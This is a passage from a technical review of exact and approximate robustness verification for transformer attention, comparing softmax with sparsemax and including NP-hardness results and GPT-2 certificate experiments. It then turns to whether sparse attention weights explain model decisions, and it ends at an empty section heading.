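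A solver can enclose such a product between planes. If a query entry q lies between q_L and q_U and a key entry k between k_L and k_U, then Liu and colleagues give these bounds on the product qk:

- at most k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U, and at most k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L
- at least k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L, and at least k_U q + q_U k − q_U k_U

Suppose both entries lie between −1 and 1. At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but the planes allow any value from −1 to 1. If the solver splits both ranges in half, the largest error in either direction drops from 1 to ¼, and another halving reduces it to 1/16. Further splitting never brings the error to zero, whereas a single split at 0 completely removes the error of a ReLU. "Exact" here means the solver keeps splitting until the remaining error is below its numerical tolerance.

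In a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax and ReLUs, reading a text of 10 tokens, sparsemax would be the smallest of the three sources of difficulty under either encoding. The shorter encoding would need 7,920 binaries for the attention weights, and sorting would need 55,440 for the tables P. The MLPs have 368,640 ReLUs, each of which needs a binary unless it is stable, and the heads have about a million products.

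### Bounds on the weights

Tight bounds can remove binary variables, so Liao and colleagues use bounds on the scores to bound each attention weight. A token's sparsemax weight never falls when its own score rises and never rises when another score rises. Token i therefore has its lowest weight when its own score is at its lower bound and all the others are at their upper bounds, and its highest weight in the opposite case. Two evaluations of sparsemax per token give both ends of the range.

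Each of the four scores can again move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The first token's weight is lowest at the scores 1.1, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.4, where the threshold is (1.1 + 1.0 − 1)/2 = 0.55 and the weight is 0.55. It is highest at 1.3, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6, where the threshold is again 0.55 and the weight is 0.75. The scores most favorable to the third token are 1.1, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6. Its score is then 0.7 below the first token's and 0.4 below the second's. These gaps total 1.1, which is more than 1, so the third token's weight is zero there and therefore everywhere in the range.

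The same method works for the softmax, as Liao and colleagues note, because its weights respond to the scores in the same directions:

| Token | Sparsemax weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|
| First (1.2 ± 0.1) | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.381 to 0.479 |
| Second (0.9 ± 0.1) | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.276 to 0.363 |
| Third (0.3 ± 0.1) | 0 | 0.148 to 0.205 |
| Fourth (−0.5 ± 0.1) | 0 | 0.065 to 0.094 |

The sparsemax ranges are about twice as wide for the first two tokens and have zero width for the others. Because the first two weights are always positive and the others are always zero, the bounds fix all four binaries of the shorter encoding, and sparsemax becomes a linear map over this range of scores. In their tests, Liao and colleagues usually found ranges about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1.

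These bounds treat each weight separately, so on their own they would allow the first two weights to add up to anything between 0.8 and 1.2, although the true sum is always 1. This is harmless in an exact encoding, because the bounds add to the constraints and don't replace them.

### Searching outwards from the input

Liao and colleagues also divide the search by distance. They first look for a misclassified input in a small ball around x, rather than anywhere within ε. If the solver proves that the ball contains none, it searches the next shell, where the distance from x lies between ε_min and ε_max, and continues outwards in equal steps. When it finds the closest misclassified input in a shell, that input is also the closest overall, because the solver has already ruled out everything nearer. If time runs out before it finds any, ε_min is still a proven lower bound on the distance to the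 closest misclassified input.

Shells help because no feature can change by more than ε_max, which gives tighter bounds everywhere in the network, especially for products. With ε = 0.05 and steps of 0.01, the first ball allows each feature a fifth of the full range. If the ranges of two factors shrink in proportion, the error of the planes around their product shrinks to 1/25. But smaller steps mean more problems to solve, up to 50 with steps of 0.001.

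### The lane-departure experiment

Liao and colleagues tested this approach on a lane-departure warning system. The model reads ten measurements of a car from the past second, each with 14 features such as its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed and the time to collision with nearby vehicles. It predicts whether the car will leave its lane within the next second and, if so, on which side and when. The data come from drone recordings of motorway traffic.

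The verified transformer has one layer, with two attention heads and an MLP with eight hidden units. Each head's queries, keys and values have four entries each. The layer normalisation is the linearised version, which omits the division. The comparison model replaces the attention heads with another MLP and has a similar number of parameters.

| Model (one layer, linearised normalisation) | Correct direction | Time correct to within 0.1 s |
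|---|---|---|
| Transformer with sparsemax | 98.31% | 88.46% |
| Transformer with softmax | 97.95% | 87.56% |
| MLP with ReLU | 97.46% | 83.55% |

With two layers, the softmax transformer scored slightly higher on direction than the sparsemax one, at 98.61 per cent against 98.52. These are the best results from training, with no spread given over repeated runs. The differences between sparsemax and softmax are small enough to ignore, so replacing softmax did not visibly worsen the results on this task.

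During verification, only the last of the ten tokens could change. The resulting problem had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binaries. Ten tokens and two heads give 20 lists of scores to sort, so the tables P would account for about 2,000 of those binaries. The shorter encoding would need 200 binaries in total for the attention weights.

Fixing nine tokens also removes most of the products that make attention difficult to verify. In a one-layer model, the fixed tokens have fixed queries, keys and values. Only the last token's score for itself has two varying factors, and only the last token's value varies. The two heads therefore contain 88 products of two varying quantities, compared with 1,600 if all ten tokens could change. This makes the experiment a fair test of the sparsemax encoding but an easy test of the quadratic part.

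It was still slow. Liao and colleagues ran the solver Gurobi on 18 processor threads, with ε = 0.05 and five random inputs:

| Method | Mean time (s) | Slowest input (s) | Mean number of problems explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 2,367 | 3,603 | 9.3 million |
| Interval bounds, but none for sparsemax | 1,704 | 3,605 | 5.4 million |
| Interval bounds including sparsemax | 950 | 2,937 | 3.1 million |
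| Shells of 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 | 0.3 million |
| Shells of 0.01 | 794 | 1,557 | 1.8 million |
| Sparsemax bounds and shells of 0.005 | 297 | 1,413 | 0.5 million |
| Sparsemax bounds and shells of 0.01 | 223 | 644 | 0.5 million |

The best combination cut the mean time from 2,367 to 223 seconds. The real speed-up is probably larger, because the plain encoding timed out on some inputs and the mean counts those runs only up to the time limit. The contribution of each technique is less clear. Adding the sparsemax bounds to shells of 0.01 made the solver more than three times as fast, but adding them to shells of 0.005 made it slightly slower, and five inputs are too few to explain the difference.

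For the robustness comparison, Liao and colleagues chose 60 inputs that both the transformer and the MLP classified correctly, and set ε to 0.03. The transformer was more robust on 26 inputs, less robust on 32, and equally robust on 2. This result is close to even, since a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time if each model were equally likely to be more robust. For some inputs, the solver had found only a lower bound on the transformer's distance after an hour, but each bound was high enough to show that the transformer was more robust, so the count is unaffected.

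The result was clearer in a second test, in which Liao and colleagues trained five models of each type and checked each on 20 inputs with a radius of 0.01. The MLPs were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in only 69. In the other 31, the closest misclassified input was at a mean distance of 0.0041. The more accurate models were therefore less robust in this application, and Liao and colleagues present this as a counterexample to tests on images that had suggested more accurate models are more robust.

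The comparison has no softmax transformer, so we can't tell whether attention or sparsemax is responsible. Sparsemax weights can change twice as fast as softmax weights, so a softmax version might do better. Liao and colleagues call their method an interim solution and stress that they tested only small networks, with about 1,600 neurons, on one dataset.

### Exact verifiers since then

Liao and colleagues published the first version of their paper in 2022, and it is still the usual reference for exact verification of transformers. Ataei (2026) and Liu and colleagues (2026) both cite it as such, and the latter add that exact methods scale less well than approximate ones. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) similarly conclude in *Vertex-Softmax* that, for softmax models, exact methods can give complete answers on small instances but don't scale to dense attention.

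The most relevant progress is in branch and bound for functions other than the ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a verifier that can split the input range of any nonlinear operation, including products and exponentials. It computes linear bounds on the network's output for each part and stops when these bounds prove the property everywhere or time runs out. It doesn't search for the closest misclassified input.

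Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers that classify colour images, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They first removed images that a simple method could verify and images on which an attack succeeded. The table gives the number of remaining images that each method verified:

| Model | Images | No branching | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting everything |
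|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Branching helped a lot, but nearly all of the gain came from splitting ReLUs. Splitting products and exponentials as well added at most two images per model. This may be because the planes that bound a product are already tight for such small input changes, since their error shrinks with the product of the two factors' ranges. These models use softmax, so robustness proofs for transformers of this size, with perturbations this small, don't require sparsemax.

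## Whether the softmax is what makes attention hard to verify

Unlike sparsemax, the softmax has no exact encoding in linear constraints and binary variables, so a verifier has to bound it between simpler functions and accept some error. The usual argument for sparsemax in verification relies on this difference and assumes that the softmax causes most of the difficulty. Rezazadeh and Davoodi say that transformers are harder to certify than simpler networks because the normalised exponential in softmax attention couples all the tokens. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to operations such as the dot products in self-attention.

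Piecewise linearity alone doesn't make verification easy. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that certifying robustness is NP-hard in general, and that most exact methods take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

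### How verifiers bound a softmax

Most verifiers that scale to large networks process one operation at a time. CROWN, a common baseline, bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions, then substitutes these backwards through the network until it has linear bounds on the output in terms of the input. A variant, α-CROWN, also tunes the slopes of these functions. Other verifiers track a zonotope, which is the set of vectors formed by adding fixed directions to a centre, with each direction multiplied by any number between −1 and 1.

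For exp(x) with x between 0 and 1, the best upper line is the chord through the two endpoints, which is 0.21 too high at x = 0.5. If x only ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, the chord is 0.05 too high at the same point. Halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter, and the same is true of the planes that bound a product of two variables. So an exponential isn't obviously worse to bound than a product.

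Computing a softmax weight takes n exponentials and a division, and the errors accumulate if a verifier bounds each step separately. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds each weight as a whole, with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. These bounds are tighter than the linear ones in earlier work on transformers.

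Bounding each weight separately still loses information. Suppose the four scores are again 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, each can move by 0.1 in either direction, and the tokens' values are fixed at 2, 4, 10 and 6. Bounding the four softmax weights separately only places the output between 3.73 and 5.03, whereas its true range is 4.13 to 4.58.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi compute that true range. The output is a weighted average of the values, so raising a token's score raises the output if the token's value is above the average of the others and lowers it otherwise. The output is therefore largest when each score is at one end of its range. If we sort the tokens by value from highest to lowest, the tokens with raised scores come first, which leaves n + 1 candidates to check instead of 2^n. In the example, the maximum has the third and fourth scores raised and the other two lowered.

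They added this step to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers. For a model that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the share of correctly classified images they could certify rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.03. This is good evidence that loose softmax bounds can be the main obstacle to verification, although the improvement came from a tighter bound, not a different attention map. The gain was smaller for a full transformer block with an MLP, tested on pictures of clothing with pixel changes of up to 0.02. The certified share of all images rose from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent, for a model that classified 70.8 per cent correctly.

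A comparison with the bounds of Wei and colleagues better shows how much error the softmax still causes. On randomly generated attention problems, Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured the gap between the proven bound and the worst output that an attack could find. Making the softmax step exact reduced this gap by 13 per cent with 4 tokens and by 20 per cent with 128. At least four fifths remained, some of it perhaps because the attacks missed the true worst case. The rest comes from information that the verifier discards around the softmax. For instance, it bounds each score separately, although the scores move together, and it bounds a token's value separately from its score, although these also move together.

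### Ataei's hardness result

Ataei argues that the softmax is not what makes attention hard to verify. The argument concerns one head with fixed weights whose input tokens vary within given sets. The task is to find the largest value of one linear readout of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the difference between two next-token scores.

If each score has its own range and the values are fixed, the sorting method above solves this exactly. The trouble starts when the tokens vary and the scores follow from them. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard with only two tokens, one of which supplies the query:

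1. The query token contains a list u of numbers between −1 and 1 that an attacker can choose freely, and the other token contains a second such list, u′.
2. The query-key matrix gives the other token the score uᵀQu′/T, where Q is a matrix of whole numbers and T is the sum of their absolute values. This score always lies between −1 and 1. The query token's score for itself is 0.
3. The other token has value 1 and the query token has value 0, whatever the attacker chooses. The output is then the other token's weight, 1/(1 + exp(−score)).
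4. This weight rises with the score, so finding the largest output means finding the largest uᵀQu′.

The expression uᵀQu′ is linear in each entry of u and u′ when the others stay fixed, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every entry is −1 or 1. If u and u′ have 50 entries each, there are 2^100 such points. A known construction turns any graph into a matrix Q for which the maximum equals four times the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. Finding the maximum cut is NP-hard, so finding the head's worst case is too.

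Approximating the maximum is also hard. Ataei considers two-token heads in which the score's range has a width between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range.

Both proofs rely on boxes, where every entry has its own range, because the corners of the boxes encode the cuts. The worst case is easy to compute if the two tokens instead vary in balls around zero and the values are fixed. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary.

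### Why a fixed query makes softmax easy

If the query is fixed, Ataei can compute the worst case for a softmax head in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy. Write h_j for the value of token j along the chosen readout. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ_j exp(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0

where s_j is the score, because we can multiply both sides by the softmax's positive denominator. With a fixed query, s_j and h_j depend only on token j. We can therefore maximise each term on its own and add up the results. The total falls as λ rises, and it reaches zero exactly at the worst-case output, so repeated halving of an interval finds it.

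This works when the tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids, and it gives an input that attains the worst case. It took a median of 0.13 seconds per case on GPT-2 small. It also covers word substitutions, where each token comes from a list of candidates. The query can then vary too, because we can try its candidates one at a time.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks that are robust by design to test verifiers. Its robustness proof for softmax attention is similarly split into two conditions. The order of the scores must stay the same, and the output must not drift far enough to change the class. Checking the order requires bounding differences between scores, which are again sums of products of queries and keys.

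### Do these results hold for sparsemax?

Ataei's paper doesn't settle whether the softmax is what makes attention hard to verify, since it mentions sparsemax only when it cites Liao and colleagues. But the hardness proof works for sparsemax if we change only the formula for the attention weight. One token's score is 0 and the other's, s, lies between −1 and 1, so the second token's sparsemax weight is (1 + s)/2. Like the softmax weight, this rises with s, so finding the largest output still means finding the largest uᵀQu′. Certifying a sparsemax head with two tokens in boxes is therefore NP-hard. The approximation proof carries over too, and 1/200 can become any fixed fraction below 1/32, because the weight is now linear in the score.

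The fixed-query method doesn't carry over, because sparsemax has no common denominator to multiply by. The problem in fact becomes NP-hard, as the following construction shows, which is not in Ataei's paper. Take the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. Divide each number by the total, so that the results w_1, …, w_m sum to 1. Then give a sparsemax head a fixed query and these tokens:

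- a fixed token with score ½ and value 1
- a fixed token with score 0 and value −2
- for each w_j, a token with value 0 whose score the attacker can set to either 0 or w_j

If the chosen scores add up to exactly ½, the threshold τ is 0, the token with value 1 has weight ½, and the output is ½. If they add up to more, the threshold rises above 0, and both that token's weight and the output drop below ½. If they add up to less, the threshold falls to −δ for some δ > 0. The tokens with values 1 and −2 each gain δ in weight, so the output is ½ − δ. The output therefore reaches ½ only if an equal split exists.

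The same argument works when the scores vary continuously. We let each score x_j take any value from 0 to w_j and set the token's value to x_j − w_j, so that choosing a score strictly between 0 and w_j lowers the output. The equal-sums problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so a rough answer for sparsemax may still be quick to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can match the accuracy of Ataei's softmax method unless P = NP.

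If only the scores vary, each within its own range, the exact bounds on sparsemax's output can be computed efficiently. For a given threshold τ, a token whose score lies between l and u has a weight between max(l − τ, 0) and max(u − τ, 0). These limits are linear in τ until τ crosses the end of a score range. With n tokens there are 2n ends, so each bound takes at most 2n + 1 linear programs. Checking only the ends of the score ranges, as one can for softmax, can miss the minimum or maximum. For example, with scores 0.5, 0 and t and values 0, 10 and 4, the output is 2.33 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1, but 2 at t = 0.5.

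| What can vary in one head | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| Each score within its own range, with fixed values | polynomial | polynomial |
| All tokens except the query, in boxes | polynomial | NP-hard |
| All tokens except the query, from lists | polynomial | NP-hard |
| The query and one key, in boxes | NP-hard | NP-hard |

These results cover worst cases, so a solver may still finish quickly on a trained head. But they show that replacing the softmax with a piecewise-linear map does not remove the underlying difficulty.

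### A certificate with a second-order gap

When the query varies, Ataei settles for a proven upper bound and shows how far it can be from the truth. The bound comes from a relaxation, a problem that a solver can handle and whose allowed solutions include every real input:

1. List the changes to the tokens and the attention weights as variables, and add a separate variable for each product of two of them. The scores and the output are then linear in these variables.
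2. Arrange the products in a matrix and require it to be positive semidefinite, a condition that true products always satisfy. This ties the products together without forcing them to be exact.
3. For each weight a_j, introduce its logarithm t_j, which is the score minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The condition a_j ≥ exp(t_j) is convex, and solvers can impose it exactly with a constraint called an exponential cone.
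4. The reverse condition isn't convex, so require only that a_j is no higher than the chord of the exponential over the range of t_j.

The chord's error is small when the scores can move only a little. For the first of the four tokens, whose softmax weight lies between 0.381 and 0.479, the chord is at most about 0.003 too high. If the scores can move by only 0.05, the error is at most about 0.0007.

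A certificate's gap is the distance between its bound and the true worst case. Ataei proves that the gap of this relaxation is second-order in the radius within which the tokens can move, and that no better order holds in general. Halving the radius therefore cuts the gap to a quarter. The output can still move about half as far, so the gap becomes half as large a share of the output's movement. A first-order gap would stay the same share.

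Treating the softmax exactly isn't enough to bound attention tightly. Suppose a token's score rises as its value falls. A method that uses only the range of each has to combine the highest score with the highest value, although no input produces both. Ataei shows that all such methods can have a first-order gap, including one that uses the exact softmax bound of Rezazadeh and Davoodi. The relaxation avoids this by keeping variables for the products of weights and tokens.

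The softmax still contributes to the remaining error. Ataei's bound on the gap has three parts, which come from the chord, the query-key products and the products of weights and values. In some heads with a fixed query, the chord alone causes a second-order gap. Sparsemax would remove the chord's part of the bound but not the other two.

### The comparison on GPT-2

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short sentences. Each token that a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a small percentage of the token's length as a vector. The table gives the median gap as a share of the output's range of movement, for heads that read from the fifth position and so attend to five tokens:

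| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

A gap of 2.17 means the bound overshoots by more than twice the distance the output can move. The certificate was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of four to twenty. It was also far slower, taking a median of 10 seconds per case with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN. With 13 tokens and a varying query, it took 382 seconds.

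Letting the query vary increased CROWN's gap about ninefold at a radius of 0.2 per cent and nineteenfold at 1 per cent. This fits Ataei's account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the query-key products, because a varying query also makes the softmax harder to bound by more than doubling how far the scores can move.

Another of Ataei's experiments estimated how much each operation contributes to the looseness of CROWN's bounds. For several GPT-2 blocks, Ataei let one token vary, subtracted the linear part of the block's effect on a head in the next layer, and ran CROWN on the remainder. The bounds were typically loose by a factor of around a hundred or more, and the looseness closely followed a predicted sum with one term for each operation. The MLP's activation function and the products of attention weights with values made up 79 to 92 per cent of that sum. The softmax, the query-key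 products and everything else made up the rest. So in this test, neither the softmax nor the query-key products that make the problem NP-hard were the main source of error.

The certificate applies to one head at a time and doesn't bound the output of a whole model. It assumes the tokens are perturbed after layer normalisation, so it doesn't cover the division in that step. Its accuracy also falls quickly as the perturbation radius grows. The second-order regime ends at a radius of about 0.4 per cent of a token's length, because small perturbations change GPT-2's scores sharply. At a radius of 1 per cent, with up to 13 tokens, the certificate came within a tenth of the output's range in only 37 per cent of cases.

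### What sparsemax still offers a verifier

Sparsemax makes proofs easier to check. If the scores are fractions, so are the threshold and the weights, and a program can verify every step in exact arithmetic. The exponential of a non-zero fraction is never a fraction, so a softmax proof has to control rounding. Controlling it matters in practice. In 230 of 60,154 cases in an early run on artificial heads, Ataei's solver returned a supposed upper bound that was lower than a value some input reached. Ataei added a correction that makes the bound safe even when the solver's answer is slightly off. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also describe a slower version of their method that rounds outwards, but their reported results use ordinary floating-point numbers.

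Existing tools for linear arithmetic can handle sparsemax directly, without a special bound for the attention map. This helps most when the scores are linear in the quantities that vary and the values are fixed, because the whole head then needs no approximation.

With sparsemax, a verifier can also prove that some weights are zero for every allowed input, as with the third and fourth tokens of the example. It can then leave out each such token's value, which removes 64 products of weight and value per token in a head of GPT-2's size. It still needs bounds on the token's 64 query-key products to show that the score is low enough for a zero weight. Those products disappear only if the query or the keys are fixed, or if the head computes its scores in some other way.

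## What an attention pattern with exact zeros shows

If a sparsemax head gives a token zero weight for some query, the token's value adds nothing to the head's output at that position. The token's score is at or below the threshold τ, so it doesn't affect the other weights either. Masking the token for this query would therefore leave the head's output exactly the same.

We can mask every pair of tokens with zero weight at once, in every head and layer, without changing the model's output. The first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same vectors, and so on through the model. Masking a token with a small softmax weight can change the output, because it raises all the other weights.

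The guarantee covers one query of one head on one input. It also depends on the word at that position, because another word there might score above τ. To show that a head ignores a whole class of words, an analyst has to reason from the query and key weights, not from a single pattern.

A positive weight shows less than a zero does, because the output-value matrix may map the attended token to almost nothing, or later layers may not use what the head writes. Each query's weights also sum to 1, so a sparsemax head has to give at least one token a positive weight even when no token is relevant.

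### Routes around a zero

A token with zero weight in one head can still affect the model's output at the same position. Another head in the same layer may attend to it, or an earlier layer may have copied its information into the vector of a token that this head does attend to. Earlier layers may also have used it to compute the query or the other tokens' vectors, in which case it influenced those tokens' scores and, through them, the threshold τ.

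Suppose a text has the tokens A, B and C, with starting vectors a, b and c. In layer 1, a head at B gives A and B weights of 0.5 each. In layer 2, a head at C gives all its weight to B. If both heads copy vectors unchanged, B's vector after layer 1 is b + 0.5a + 0.5b, or 0.5a + 1.5b. A therefore contributes a quarter of the vector that the layer 2 head copies to C, even though that head gives A zero weight.

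In later layers, an attention pattern relates positions in the text, and the vector at a position may carry information about many words. In the first layer, however, each token's vector depends only on the token and its position, so a zero weight means that the word at that position adds nothing to the head's output.

We can combine zeros across layers by drawing a link for every nonzero weight in every head, and a link from each position to itself in the next layer. If no path leads from a token to the final position, a small enough change to that token's starting vector can't change the output there, provided no score lies exactly at its threshold. But such tokens are probably rare in models with many heads. If each of 12 heads attends to three tokens, information can reach a position from 36 others in one layer and from more than 1,300 in two.

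### The 2016 inference experiment

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Their dataset had 570,000 English sentence pairs. They used two recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a state vector at each word. One network read the premise, and the other started from the premise's last state and read the hypothesis. The attention step scored each premise state against the last hypothesis state. The classifier received the last hypothesis state and the attention-weighted average of the premise states.

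| Attention | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| A separate sigmoid for each word | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Softmax was slightly better on the development set and sparsemax on the test set, so neither has a clear advantage in accuracy.

Martins and Astudillo argued that the sparsemax weights were easier to interpret, and showed four examples. In one, the premise describes a boy who rides a camel through a crowd while on the phone, and the hypothesis is that a boy is riding an animal. Only "rides", "on" and "camel" received nonzero weight. In another, the premise describes a girl in a pink coat who plays with a yellow toy golf club, and the hypothesis is that she is wearing a blue jacket. The model selected "a pink coat" and "yellow".

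These selections look sensible, but they don't show that the model ignored the other words. The network's state at "camel" also reflects the words before it, including "boy". Information from the whole premise can also reach the classifier without attention, because the hypothesis network starts from the premise's last state. The model without attention scored only 1.21 points lower than the sparsemax model, so the final states alone carry most of the information needed for the task. Martins and Astudillo also didn't test whether the selected words were enough to produce the right answer.

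### Heads that learn how sparse to be

Correia and colleagues introduced entmax to the transformer in 2019 and let each head learn its own α. They set α = 1 + sigmoid(a), where a is a learned number, so α lies between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). Their translation models had 144 heads, with six layers of eight heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (encoder), within the translation (decoder), and from the translation to the source.

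Training α requires the rate at which each weight changes with it. Correia and colleagues derived this for tokens in the support:

∂p_i/∂α = (p_i − p̃_i)/(α − 1)² + (h_i − p̃_i Σ_j h_j)/(α − 1)

Here h_i is −p_i log p_i, and p̃_i is p_i^(2−α) divided by the sum of these powers over the support. Tokens outside the support have a rate of zero. For the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 at α = 1.5, the rates are +0.23, +0.04, −0.27 and 0, so increasing α moves weight from the third token mostly to the first.

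They trained on four language pairs and measured translation quality in BLEU:

| Attention | German–English | Japanese–English | Romanian–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.79 | 21.57 | 32.70 | 26.02 |
| 1.5-entmax | 29.83 | 22.13 | 33.10 | 25.89 |
| Learned α | 29.90 | 21.74 | 32.89 | 26.93 |

The sparse models did about as well as softmax or slightly better. The largest gain, 0.91 for English–German, may be partly due to chance, because Correia and colleagues report only one score per model. Training ran at 90 per cent of the softmax speed with α = 1.5 and 75 per cent with learned α.

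In the English–German model, most heads started by lowering α, and some raised it again after about a thousand training steps. The encoder heads settled into two groups, one near sparsemax and the other between softmax and 1.5-entmax. Correia and colleagues therefore suggest that a transformer with only sparse heads may be suboptimal. That would count against using sparsemax in every head, though a sparsemax head can spread its weight by shrinking its scores.

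They then looked for heads with a recognisable role:

| Role | Measure | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | Median weight on it | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Join pieces of a word | Scores of the two best heads | 80% or less | 83.3%, 85.6% | 88.5%, 89.8% |
| Link a question word to the question mark | Average weight on the mark | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |

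The head that best joined word pieces had an α of 1.91. It usually attended only to the current token, but when a word was split, it spread its weight over two or three neighbouring pieces. It was in the first encoder layer, so its weights apply to the word pieces themselves.

Exact zeros made such heads easier to find, but two of the three roles are just as visible with softmax. In the model where α is learned, the question-mark head has α = 1.05, which is almost softmax. Correia and colleagues studied where heads attend and didn't try to explain individual translations, so their results don't measure how much any of the heads affected the output.

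### Do sparse weights point to the important words?

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention picks out a few words that determine a model's answer. They trained classifiers on film reviews from IMDb, shorter ones from SST, and newsgroup posts. One model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and the other was a transformer with two layers of one head each. In both, an attention step weighted the encoder's output states, one per word, before classification.

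They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's starting vector, and the leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when they delete the word. They expressed each measure as a share of its total over all words.

They first checked how closely each state corresponds to a single word. For each state, they computed the entropy of the words' shares of influence on it and divided it by the maximum possible entropy, so 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. If 25 of 100 words had equal influence and the others had none, the result would be 0.70. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. A typical state therefore depended on many words with either map.

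Next they compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and of the states. The table gives the average rank correlation for the gradient measure, where 1 means the same order:

| Model and data | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
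| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparsemax weights agree very well with the importance of the states. Part of this agreement follows from the definition, because a state with zero weight also has a zero gradient through the attention step. The weights agree much less with the importance of the words, as we would expect if each state mixes many words.

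Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention a worse guide to a model's decisions, but the evidence is mixed. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as they made attention sparser. Across both measures, both models and all three datasets, however, the correlation was lower with sparsemax than with softmax in seven cases and higher in five. They also suggest that sparse attention tends to make states mix information from more words, yet in five of six cases the influence on a state had slightly lower entropy with sparsemax, meaning it was less spread out.

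Their test of whether sparser attention concentrates importance on fewer words is inconclusive. They report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between the sparsity parameter and the entropy of word importance. By their definition, a larger parameter gives sparser attention, so this would mean that sparser attention does concentrate importance on fewer words. They conclude the opposite, so either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong. However, the entropy was high at every level of sparsity, so no setting reduced the decision to a few words.

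### The debate over attention as explanation

This study is part of a longer dispute, which Meister and colleagues recount. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights correlated only weakly with measures of word importance and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached similar results. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models whose attention weights were misleading explanations of their decisions.

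Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a weak correlation between attention and importance measures doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, since those measures aren't ground truth either. They also questioned the argument from alternative weights, because changing a trained model's attention while keeping its other parameters fixed may produce weights that don't suit the rest of the model. They therefore trained new models whose attention had to differ from the original's.

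Meister and colleagues repeated both versions of this test. For the LSTM on IMDb, accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent when they changed only the attention, but stayed at 90 per cent when they trained a new model. They infer that the new model had moved information about the words to different states. That explains how two models can attend to different positions and still use the same words.

In contrast, Treviso and Martins (2020) found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions, as judged by their own measure. Meister and colleagues acknowledge this result and call for tests with other measures.

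The dispute is mostly about whether a large attention weight marks an important word. When a weight is exactly zero, masking the token provably leaves the head's output unchanged, regardless of how importance is measured. But in later layers, this is a claim about a hidden state rather than a word, so the main finding of Meister and colleagues still applies. Their models were small classifiers, and hidden states in a large language model may mix information from different words to a quite different degree.

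### Making attention sparse after training

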